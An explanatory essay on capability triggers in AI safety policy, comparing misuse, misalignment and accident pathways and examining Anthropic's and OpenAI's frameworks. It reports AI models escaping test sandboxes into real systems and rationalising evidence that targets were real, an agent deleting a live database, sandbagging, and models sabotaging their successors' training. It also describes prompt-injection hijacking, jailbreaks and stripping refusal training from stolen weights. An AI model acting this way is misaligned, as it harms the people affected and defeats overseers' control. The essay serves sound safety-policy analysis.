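# Capability triggers as a hedge across AI misuse, misalignment and accident

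## Dangerous capabilities and the three pathways to harm

A capability trigger is a rule that requires specified precautions once an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a specified dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. AI companies began writing such rules into voluntary safety policies in September 2023, and the idea has since appeared in legislation. The rule depends on what the system can do, so nobody first has to establish whether the harm would come from a criminal user's intent, the system's own intent, or an accident. Supporters consider this its main strength because intentions are hard to know in advance. Critics object that it imposes the heaviest precautions on the most capable systems even when there is good evidence about how those systems behave.

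Computer security offers an example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find previously unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, put the model in a sealed container with a program and its source code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, ran the program to check, and reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration attack. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal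 security training asked the model for an attack overnight and had a complete one in the morning.

AI models quickly became better at exploiting software flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while the later Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

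Suppose a model of this kind breaks into a hospital's network. A criminal might have directed it to. Or the model might have met an obstacle during a permitted task and broken in to get past it, though nobody had asked it to. Or testers might have given it a mock target and told it the network was sealed, when a misconfiguration had left the internet within reach, so it attacked the hospital as part of the exercise. Each case has a counterpart from 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports on a criminal group's AI-built exploit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got out of an isolated test and into another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that had an internet connection their testers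 didn't know about.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

The model's skill is the same in all three versions of the hospital story. Capability means what a system can do when someone, or the system itself, tries to get it done. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, defines capability to include both how competently a system performs a task and under what conditions. Mythos Preview searched for flaws over many attempts, with tools for running and debugging code. A tester who allowed it one attempt and no tools would have underestimated what it can do. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do.

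Propensity is what a system tends to do in given circumstances when it could act otherwise. *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. A coding test would reveal that system's ability but not its propensity. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* quotes the research group Apollo Research, which observes that a chatbot that politely declines to write abusive text has a propensity not to write it but is still able to, as users find when they "jailbreak" it by wording their prompts to get round its restrictions. Propensity concerns which actions a model favours, whatever its motives, so a model could be prone to breaking into networks without having anything that resembles a wish to hurt people.

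Affordances are the access, tools, permissions and reliance that people give a system in a particular use. Bengio and colleagues use the term "deployment environment" for nearly the same thing, and they emphasize how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system has for acting on the world, and which actions it is authorized to take. Inside its container, Mythos Preview could write attacks on every major web browser but could not reach anyone's browser. An accidental network connection would have immediately given it that access without changing its capability or propensity.

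Bengio and colleagues use this division to analyse how an AI system might escape human control. In their account, escape would require sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and affordances that give the system the opportunity. A precaution can work on any of the three. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its propensity, and cutting it off from the internet changes its affordances. A capability trigger uses capability as the signal that precautions are due, even though most of those precautions act on propensity or affordances.

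### Sorting harm by who intends it

A pathway is a route from an AI system to harm, and researchers commonly sort pathways by whose intention is behind the harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a version of this scheme for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence; they plan for systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.) Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses the system to cause, like the criminal's attack on the hospital. Misalignment is when the system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not authorise and would reject, like the break-in to get past an obstacle. An accident is harm that neither a person nor the system intends. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake, and give the example of an AI agent running a power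 grid that burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

Their own definitions are narrower in two ways. They count as misuse only what a user does against the developer's wishes, which excludes a developer who uses its own system to cause harm. They also require that a misaligned system cause harm knowingly, although they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include ingrained biases and cases where training has convinced a model that a harmful action is good. A definition based on what people authorised has the practical advantage that nobody has to determine what a model knew.

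Shah and colleagues sort risks by intent because the remedies differ. Against a malicious user, a developer restricts who can reach the dangerous capability. Against a misaligned model, it tries to train the model better and, in case that fails, treats the model as an untrusted insider. They set mistakes aside because they judge that ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should work about as well on AI errors. That judgement applies only to harm on the scale of humanity. A misconfigured test that took down one hospital would fall well below that scale but would still warrant precautions.

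The pathways also overlap. A misaligned model might enlist a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers produced in training that allow anyone who holds them to run the model. The intention behind a harmful act can also be hard to determine, even afterwards. In July 2026 Anthropic described its misconfigured tests as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September it had concluded that the models' conduct was misaligned, since they had explained away evidence that their targets were real. A developer who sets precautions before release has far less evidence than these investigators, who had full transcripts of what the models did and wrote and still changed their minds.

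The argument over triggers leaves out structural risk, a category in an older division of AI risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that most discussion fell under two headings, misuse and accident. Accident then covered any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, so misalignment had no heading of its own. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on one prominent reading this helped to bring the war about, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

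A risk is structural when changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. No single system is responsible, so no system's capability could trigger a rule, and the case for capability triggers does not cover structural risk. The boundary is not always clear, because structural pressure can also contribute to an apparent accident. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. A rule tied to the car's capabilities would not have reduced that pressure.

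### How a trigger works

A capability trigger has three parts: a threshold, which is the level of capability at which a rule applies; a test of whether a system has reached it; and a precaution that is then required. In its simplest form, it is an if-then commitment: if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will hold back release or further development until certain protections are in place. "If-then commitment" is the broader term, because the condition could be something other than a capability, such as a reported incident. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, and a regulator can impose one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety policies, nine of which included capability thresholds.

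The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example involving weapons of mass destruction. The threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has that ability, its developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

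Testers cannot run the ideal experiment, which would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, give a second group the same equipment but not the model, and compare how many in each group succeeded in making and releasing the weapon. Instead, they can ask volunteers to carry out comparable laboratory work on something harmless, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is cheap. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably a long way from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. A cautious developer therefore leaves a margin by introducing the precautions when the results suggest that the threshold is near.

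Such commitments appeal partly because people can agree on them while disagreeing about the future. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year and someone who never expects it can accept the same rule, since the second person thinks the rule will require little more than running tests. Advocates of capability triggers hope people can also agree on them while disagreeing about intent. Testers can find out whether a model can break into hardened software without deciding whether to fear the user, the model or a careless configuration. The weapons example only partly achieves this, because its threshold mentions a malicious person and its precautions are aimed at one. A model that refuses every dangerous request from users could still do damage during its own work.

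Military planners face a similar difficulty, and have long had a maxim that they should prepare for what an adversary can do rather than what it seems to intend. Intentions are hidden, and a crisis or a new government can change them suddenly. Armed forces take years to build, and many of their components, such as ships, airfields and munitions plants, are hard to conceal. A planner who wrongly trusted a rival's peaceful intentions would have no time to build the forces needed. Governments do not follow the maxim strictly, since hardly any arm against the full strength of their allies. Those who favour capability triggers apply the same reasoning to AI.

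In the security case, such caution also keeps a useful tool from defenders. A model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for the people who would repair them, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the most in the long run. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. This kept it from criminals outside that group, but also from hospital technicians who might have used it to check their own networks. Can a developer or a government set precautions without knowing whose intent is the threat, and what is lost by doing so?

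## The argument that capability is the common factor

The case for setting precautions without knowing whose intent is the threat has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious harm by any pathway requires a system that is capable of it.
2. Testers can measure capability better than anyone can measure intent.
3. Some safeguards work whatever the source of the threat.
4. Developers and regulators can therefore key precautions to capability alone.

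The conclusion applies only to the safeguards that the third premise describes. Even if a safeguard protects against every pathway, its burdens could outweigh the harm it prevents, so the argument also needs estimates of both.

### What the premises require

If "capable" means having everything needed to cause a harm, it is nearly a truism that harm requires capability. A trigger must be tied to a more specific ability, such as writing working attacks on hardened software, that testers can identify and without which the harm would be very unlikely. Ideally, that ability would also become dangerous at about the same level on every pathway, but there is reason to doubt that it does.

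A person who misuses a model brings skills of their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses an assisted user's effective capability as a function of the user's unaided capability, the AI system's capability, and the user's outside access. The function is schematic, with no numerical values, and allows for the possibility that assistance makes no difference. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder on which each actor already has some rungs and AI supplies others. A state weapons laboratory might lack one rung, and a novice nearly all of them. A misaligned model acting alone would have to supply every rung except those it could get by hiring people or using other AI systems.

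Such a model would also need abilities that a criminal's tool does not. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities. Most are offensive, such as hacking and acquiring weapons, but some would mainly help a model evade oversight, such as situational awareness, which includes being able to tell a test from real use. A model could therefore be dangerous in a criminal's hands well before it was dangerous by itself. The most direct evidence on misuse comes from trials that compare what people achieve with and without a model. CSIS recommends that tests assess how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm, and not only whether it can complete a task.

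The premise about measurement is only that capability is easier to test than propensity, so it can hold even if capability tests are poor. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* gives reasons to expect this difference. A capability test usually has a clear definition of success, whereas a propensity test requires someone to decide first which behaviours count as the same kind, and other researchers may draw the boundaries differently. Propensity testers also more often need to see how the model did a task, while a capability test may need only the result. Shevlane and colleagues likewise expected propensity tests to be harder to build, because they have to show that a model behaves well across a very wide range of settings. If a model says it does not object to being shut down, that is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

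Human intent is also hard for a developer to measure. A company can test its own model for hacking skill, but it has no comparable way to find out how many hackers there are. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they want.

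Even so, capability tests can miss things. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that tests for misuse work only if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief leaks them, attackers can study the model as closely as the testers can. Shevlane and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. The premise would be much weaker if models could hide their abilities from testers as easily as their tendencies, so evidence on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test, is directly relevant.

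Protecting a model's weights is the clearest example supporting the premise about safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments notes that many different threats call for this measure, and that it would plausibly help against threats nobody has yet thought of. It guards against theft and also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out. Shah and colleagues sort risks by intent because the remedies differ, but this is consistent with the premise, which claims only that some safeguards are shared. How much a capability trigger can hedge depends on what those shared safeguards cover.

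### Two observers who disagree about intent

Risk can be approximated by multiplying two chances for each pathway and adding up the results:

**risk ≈ sum over pathways of (chance of an attempt or slip) × (chance that it succeeds, given capability)**

Either a criminal or the model itself may make the attempt. For accidents, the equivalent of an attempt is a slip, which "succeeds" if it leads to serious harm. Adding the probabilities for each pathway overstates the total, because two pathways could lead to harm at once, but the error is small when the probabilities are small.

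As an illustration, suppose two observers assess the same model. Observer A worries mainly about criminals, and Observer B about the model itself. They agree that an attempt or slip has a 0.1 chance of success if the model is above the capability threshold and a 0.001 chance below it. The table gives their estimates, with the resulting risk for a model above the threshold.

| Pathway | A: chance of attempt or slip | B: chance of attempt or slip | A: risk above threshold | B: risk above threshold |
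|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Misalignment | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Accident | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Total | 0.37 | 0.37 | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Below the threshold, both totals fall to 0.037%. If serious harm would cost 1,000 units, the expected loss is 37 units above the threshold and 0.37 below it. Suppose a shared safeguard costs 10 units and removes 80% of the risk on every pathway. Its benefit is 29.6 units above the threshold and about 0.3 below it. Both observers should therefore adopt the safeguard above the threshold but not below it, although they would give different reasons for wanting it.

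The totals match only because B's three estimates are A's in a different order, but the two could agree about the safeguard without matching totals. Above the threshold, the safeguard is worth using for anyone whose estimates sum to more than 0.125, about a third of the observers' 0.37. Below the threshold, it would not be worth using even if an attempt or slip were certain on every pathway, because it would avert only 2.4 units of loss. Strong evidence that a model behaves well could still bring someone's sum below 0.125, and that person would decline the safeguard even for a highly capable model.

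The result depends more heavily on the hundredfold jump in the chance of success. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox exploits was roughly this large, although an exploit in a test is far short of a completed attack. If ability grows more gradually, the observers have to decide where to set the threshold. With estimates that sum to 0.37, the safeguard becomes worthwhile when the chance of success reaches about 3.4%. Someone who expected twice as many attempts would want it at 1.7%. People who agree that a very capable model needs precautions can therefore disagree about when to begin them.

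The size of the loss also matters. If serious harm caused a loss of 100,000 units, the safeguard would reduce expected loss by 29.6 units even below the threshold. The developer should then adopt the safeguard at once or set the threshold much lower, rather than wait for the dangerous capability.

The example also assumes that one level of capability is equally dangerous on every pathway. Suppose a model can help a skilled criminal but cannot yet do much by itself, so misuse succeeds with probability 0.1 and each of the other two pathways with probability 0.01. The safeguard is then worth 24.6 units to A but only 6.6 to B, who would refuse to give up 10 units for it. The observers would also disagree about a safeguard that reduced only the misuse risk. If it removed 80% of that risk, it would be worth 24 units to A and 4 to B.

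The chance of an attempt may also change with capability. Shah and colleagues expect that AI that makes attacks more destructive will give people more reason to attack and make more people able to cause severe harm. Misuse risk would then rise faster than if only the chance of success rose, which strengthens the case for a trigger. With accidents, however, the chance of a slip may fall as capability rises.

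### Accidents and the tasks people hand over

Shah and colleagues list improving AI capabilities among the remedies for AI mistakes. A more capable version of their power-grid agent might check the line's condition first. Many accidents require no dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. A threshold for hacking or weapons expertise would not catch such an agent.

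Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable models are also more reliable in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service for an airline. Each model attempted each task five times, and the researchers also reworded instructions and introduced faults such as tools that stopped responding. Over that period, accuracy improved much more than reliability did. Models that could solve a task often failed on some attempts, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

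The same tests showed more encouraging results on rule-breaking. In the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke constraints far less often than older ones, and each company's most capable models complied best. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The evidence is limited because the researchers used only 26 tasks from this benchmark and had a language model judge the violations. Still, it suggests that slips can become rarer as models improve, at least when the task stays the same.

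In practice the job changes, because people give better systems more to do. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety risk by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity. Suppose an older agent drafts emails and makes ten mistakes in a thousand tasks, each causing one unit of loss. A newer agent makes only two mistakes in a thousand, but its owners have let it send payments, so each mistake causes 20 units of loss. The expected loss per thousand tasks has risen from 10 units to 40. If the newer agent had only drafted emails, the loss would have fallen to 2 units, so the whole increase comes from letting it send payments.

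An average can also hide the most serious accidents. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time could cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They recommend stricter reliability requirements as an agent gains autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does. Such a rule would apply when people hand over control, whether or not the agent had crossed a capability threshold.

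More capable models may also fail differently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, a consistent tendency towards the same wrong result, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. The researchers gave models the same questions at least 30 times and calculated how much of the total error came from variance. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 model family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

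Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the accident pathway deserves more weight than either observer gave it. But they measured unpredictable misbehaviour as a share of all errors, and that share can grow without more accidents if total errors are falling. They also used models from 2025 on tasks with known right answers, so we can infer little from the finding about how much harm an error would do in a power station or a bank.

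The first premise holds for one important group of accidents, those in which a model's dangerous ability causes harm that nobody intended. For example, if testers wrongly believe a network is sealed, a model can attack a real hospital through it only if it knows how to break into networks. The premise is backwards for accidents caused by a lack of skill, which become less likely as capability grows, so accident risk as a whole need not rise steadily with capability. The Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges the related limit that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many smaller incidents.

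### Cases that fit more than one pathway

Sorting harms by intent is sometimes impossible even when the facts are clear. For example, a criminal might hide instructions in a web page that cause an AI agent, while running an errand for its user, to send the user's files to the criminal. This looks like misuse because the criminal meant harm, but it also looks like misalignment because the agent did something that both its user and its developer would reject. The chance of harm depends on how often criminals try this, how readily the agent follows strangers' instructions, and what it has the skill and access to do.

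The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that anyone who holds a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and cites experiments that removed such training from Meta's Llama 2 models. Someone who stole the weights could go further and retrain the model to pursue harmful aims on its own. The theft is misuse, but the resulting model might later act without any instruction from the thief. The developer's findings about the original model's propensities would no longer apply, but much of the model's skill would remain. This is one of the better reasons for giving capability a special place in the rules.

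The third case is an insider who secretly trains a hidden goal into a model. The model is a tool that works as the insider intended, but it is misaligned from the point of view of everyone else at the company. Shevlane and colleagues write that a developer's security has to cover threats from staff and contractors, as well as from outsiders and the model itself.

Investigators may also be unable to tell which case they have. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an agent that is assigned to free up storage space and deletes a company's live database. The agent may have been pursuing its authorised objective by wildly excessive means, or it may have abandoned that objective and adopted destruction as its aim. The command is identical either way. The agent may also not have realised that the database was in use, which would make the deletion an accident.

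Cases like the hijacked agent can count as either misuse or misalignment without changing the total risk, as long as each is counted only once. A capability trigger is useful here because nobody has to settle the classification before taking precautions. Choosing the precautions is harder. Shah and colleagues, who accept that their own categories overlap, suggest combining the measures for each pathway involved, but leave open whether some combinations need measures of their own.

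### Where the argument comes from

The four-step argument is a reconstruction from several works, some of which hedge between pathways more openly than others. Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, come closest to stating the hedge. They propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". Extreme harm might mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The assumption lets a developer consider what would happen if someone, or the model, tried to cause such harm, without predicting which it would be.

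Shevlane and colleagues did not think capability was enough to decide what happens next, however. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from tests of propensity, that the model will behave as intended. These tests should check, among other things, whether the model resists malicious users, so propensity matters for misuse as well as misalignment. They also set aside harm from incompetence because they considered existing tests of accuracy and robustness better suited to it. Their hedge therefore covers misuse and misalignment, and extending it to accidents runs into the difficulties described above.

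If-then commitments were originally a hedge against uncertainty about timing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on it, recommended them chiefly as a compromise between people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. He only implies that they also hedge against uncertainty about intent, when he remarks that many threats call for similar safeguards. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* extends the form to behaviour, proposing that companies act as though they had promised years ago to pause development if AI systems showed signs of deception or misalignment.

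Later that year, Karnofsky (2024) set out criteria for choosing trigger capabilities, which he calls tripwires, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. In principle, the safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying or restricting beneficial uses. The two observers made the same comparison between 29.6 units and 10. Karnofsky looked for threats with a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, even after society had responded. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because early incidents could lead banks to improve their defences before the losses became very large.

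Karnofsky suggested six tripwires. Some involve a human user, such as the ability to guide a nonexpert through making a chemical or biological weapon. Others, such as the ability to speed up AI research dramatically, don't specify a user. The safeguards he had in mind include protection against both power-seeking models and users who make dangerous requests. His tripwires could therefore serve people who disagree about intent, although the criteria concern the size of the danger and the burden of averting it.

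Karnofsky also suggested pairing each tripwire with the hardest feasible test, which he calls a limit eval. For the weapons tripwire, this would be harmless laboratory work used as a substitute for actual weapons work. If a model passed, testers would have no practical way left to rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, although the result would not prove that it could. He thinks developers should arguably then act as though the danger were real.

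Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which cap the likelihood and severity of harm directly. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they concern the harm itself and allow regulators to treat different dangers consistently. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many malicious people there are, how willing they are to act, and how well society has prepared.

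Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, similarly calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, but warns that on their own they may miss how people use a system after its release. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

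Koessler and colleagues defend capability thresholds mainly because they are easier to apply, and at most imply that the thresholds hedge over intent. A developer that follows their method does not need to know which pathway the attempts and slips will come from, but it does need to estimate how many to expect, and it has reason to move the threshold when that estimate changes. In the two-observer example, the safeguard became worth adopting at a total risk of 1.25%. Dividing that figure by the expected number of attempts and slips gives the capability threshold, which is a 3.4% chance of success if the number is 0.37 and a 10% chance if it is 0.125. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may set their thresholds too strictly if they consider only whether a capability could cause great harm, and not how likely that harm is.

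## How company policies and laws word the trigger

A rule can cover harm regardless of who intends it only if its wording leaves intent open, and existing rules only partly do this. Some thresholds are neutral about intent because they describe an ability without saying who would use it. Others assume misuse because they describe help for a particular kind of person, or assume misalignment because they describe a model's ability to evade its developer's control. A few depend on both what the system can do and how people use it. The precautions matter as much as the thresholds, because a neutral threshold can still lead to a precaution against only one kind of threat.

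### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, has a table with four rows, each starting from a "capability or usage threshold". For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer whose system crosses the threshold should be able to make a strong case that certain people or systems will not cause a catastrophe.

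Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and both assume a malicious user. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. The developer should then be able to argue that neither using its products nor stealing the model's weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to build something with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The argument then has to cover well-funded attackers too, which Anthropic expects to require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the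 research organisation RAND.

A model able to build such a weapon by itself would very probably also cross both weapons thresholds, since it could do the same work for a person. But its developer would have to make a case only about the risks from users and from people who steal the model. Neither threshold requires evidence about what the model might do unprompted.

An assumption about who is dangerous can also shape the details of the precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard for weapons-capable models to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's refusals across the board, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The change is sensible if the threat is a user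 who wants a weapon, but it would be a poor choice if the worry were an employee who wanted to retrain the model in secret.

A system crosses Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". Anthropic's main near-term concern is a system widely used inside a major AI company, which could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

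The condition covers more than the misalignment named in its heading. An insider who secretly trained a model to sabotage its successors would be directing it deliberately, and a training process that produced the same aim by mistake would be directing it inadvertently. Nobody has to decide which is likelier before applying the threshold, and the same is true of the test that Shevlane and colleagues proposed. Neither covers ordinary blunders. If a system ruined a safety test through incompetence, nothing would have directed it towards sabotage, even inadvertently.

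Access and reliance are affordances, so a system can cross this threshold without any change to the model. A company might cross it as soon as it gives an agent control of its training code, and might go back below it by withdrawing that access. To apply such a trigger, the company has to track how its own staff use the system, because tests of the model don't measure this.

Evidence about what a system tends to do becomes relevant only after the system has crossed the capability threshold. While sabotage is merely plausible, Anthropic thinks the developer's argument can rely mainly on what the system cannot do. As sabotage becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that the system does not tend to deceive or sabotage its users.

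Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Its wording doesn't mention an attacker. For now the company assesses only AI research. It would treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

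Once a model crosses this threshold, the developer should be able to argue that no user, even one backed by a leading state, and no one who steals the weights will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the model itself has acquired dangerous goals. Because this neutral threshold leads to precautions against users, thieves, insiders and the model at once, it is the closest the policy comes to a full hedge over intent.

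It is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research but progress slows for other reasons, leaving the overall pace steady, because the trend would give no reason to expect further acceleration. The doubling test therefore depends partly on how fast AI is advancing overall, not only on a model's own abilities.

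None of the four thresholds covers hacking, the skill in the hospital example, so even a model that could break into hardened networks would not cross any of them by that skill alone. Anthropic had nevertheless restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, so a company may take precautions that its written thresholds don't require. But outsiders can't rely on such decisions as they could on a published rule.

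### What version 3.0 did to the force of the triggers

METR found that company safety policies commonly include a promise to halt development if models gain dangerous capabilities before the protections are in place. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic now states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

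Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective-action problem. It argues that society should be concerned with the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to build protections while others continued without any, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

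How closely Anthropic's plans match its recommendations to the industry varies by threshold, and its commitments are weakest for the capabilities it considers most dangerous. For known weapons and misaligned systems, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations but does not guarantee it. For novel weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses, but does not commit to the level of security it recommends to the industry. For automated research, it promises extensive work, including ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development activity and external review of its risk reports, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

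Some firm obligations remain, and most concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the corresponding standard. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. If it has a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, Anthropic also promises to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument for its own, Anthropic will match their protections.

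Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the collective-action argument describes. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases. The earlier commitment did not depend on what competitors did, and a sceptic will say that this made it valuable. But a promise that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, and the new text at least states in advance when competition would change the company's decision.

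Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In earlier versions, each level of capability had a list of required controls, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic came to regard such lists as too rigid for future models and now asks for an argument that the risk is low. Developers can adapt an argument to new threats, but the company acknowledges that they may differ greatly on what counts as a good one. It suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge which arguments are adequate.

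### OpenAI's capability levels and separate safeguards

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released in April, keeps a more traditional design in which reaching a capability level triggers required safeguards. It has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must be able to measure the capability, and people must not have been able to cause the harm with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

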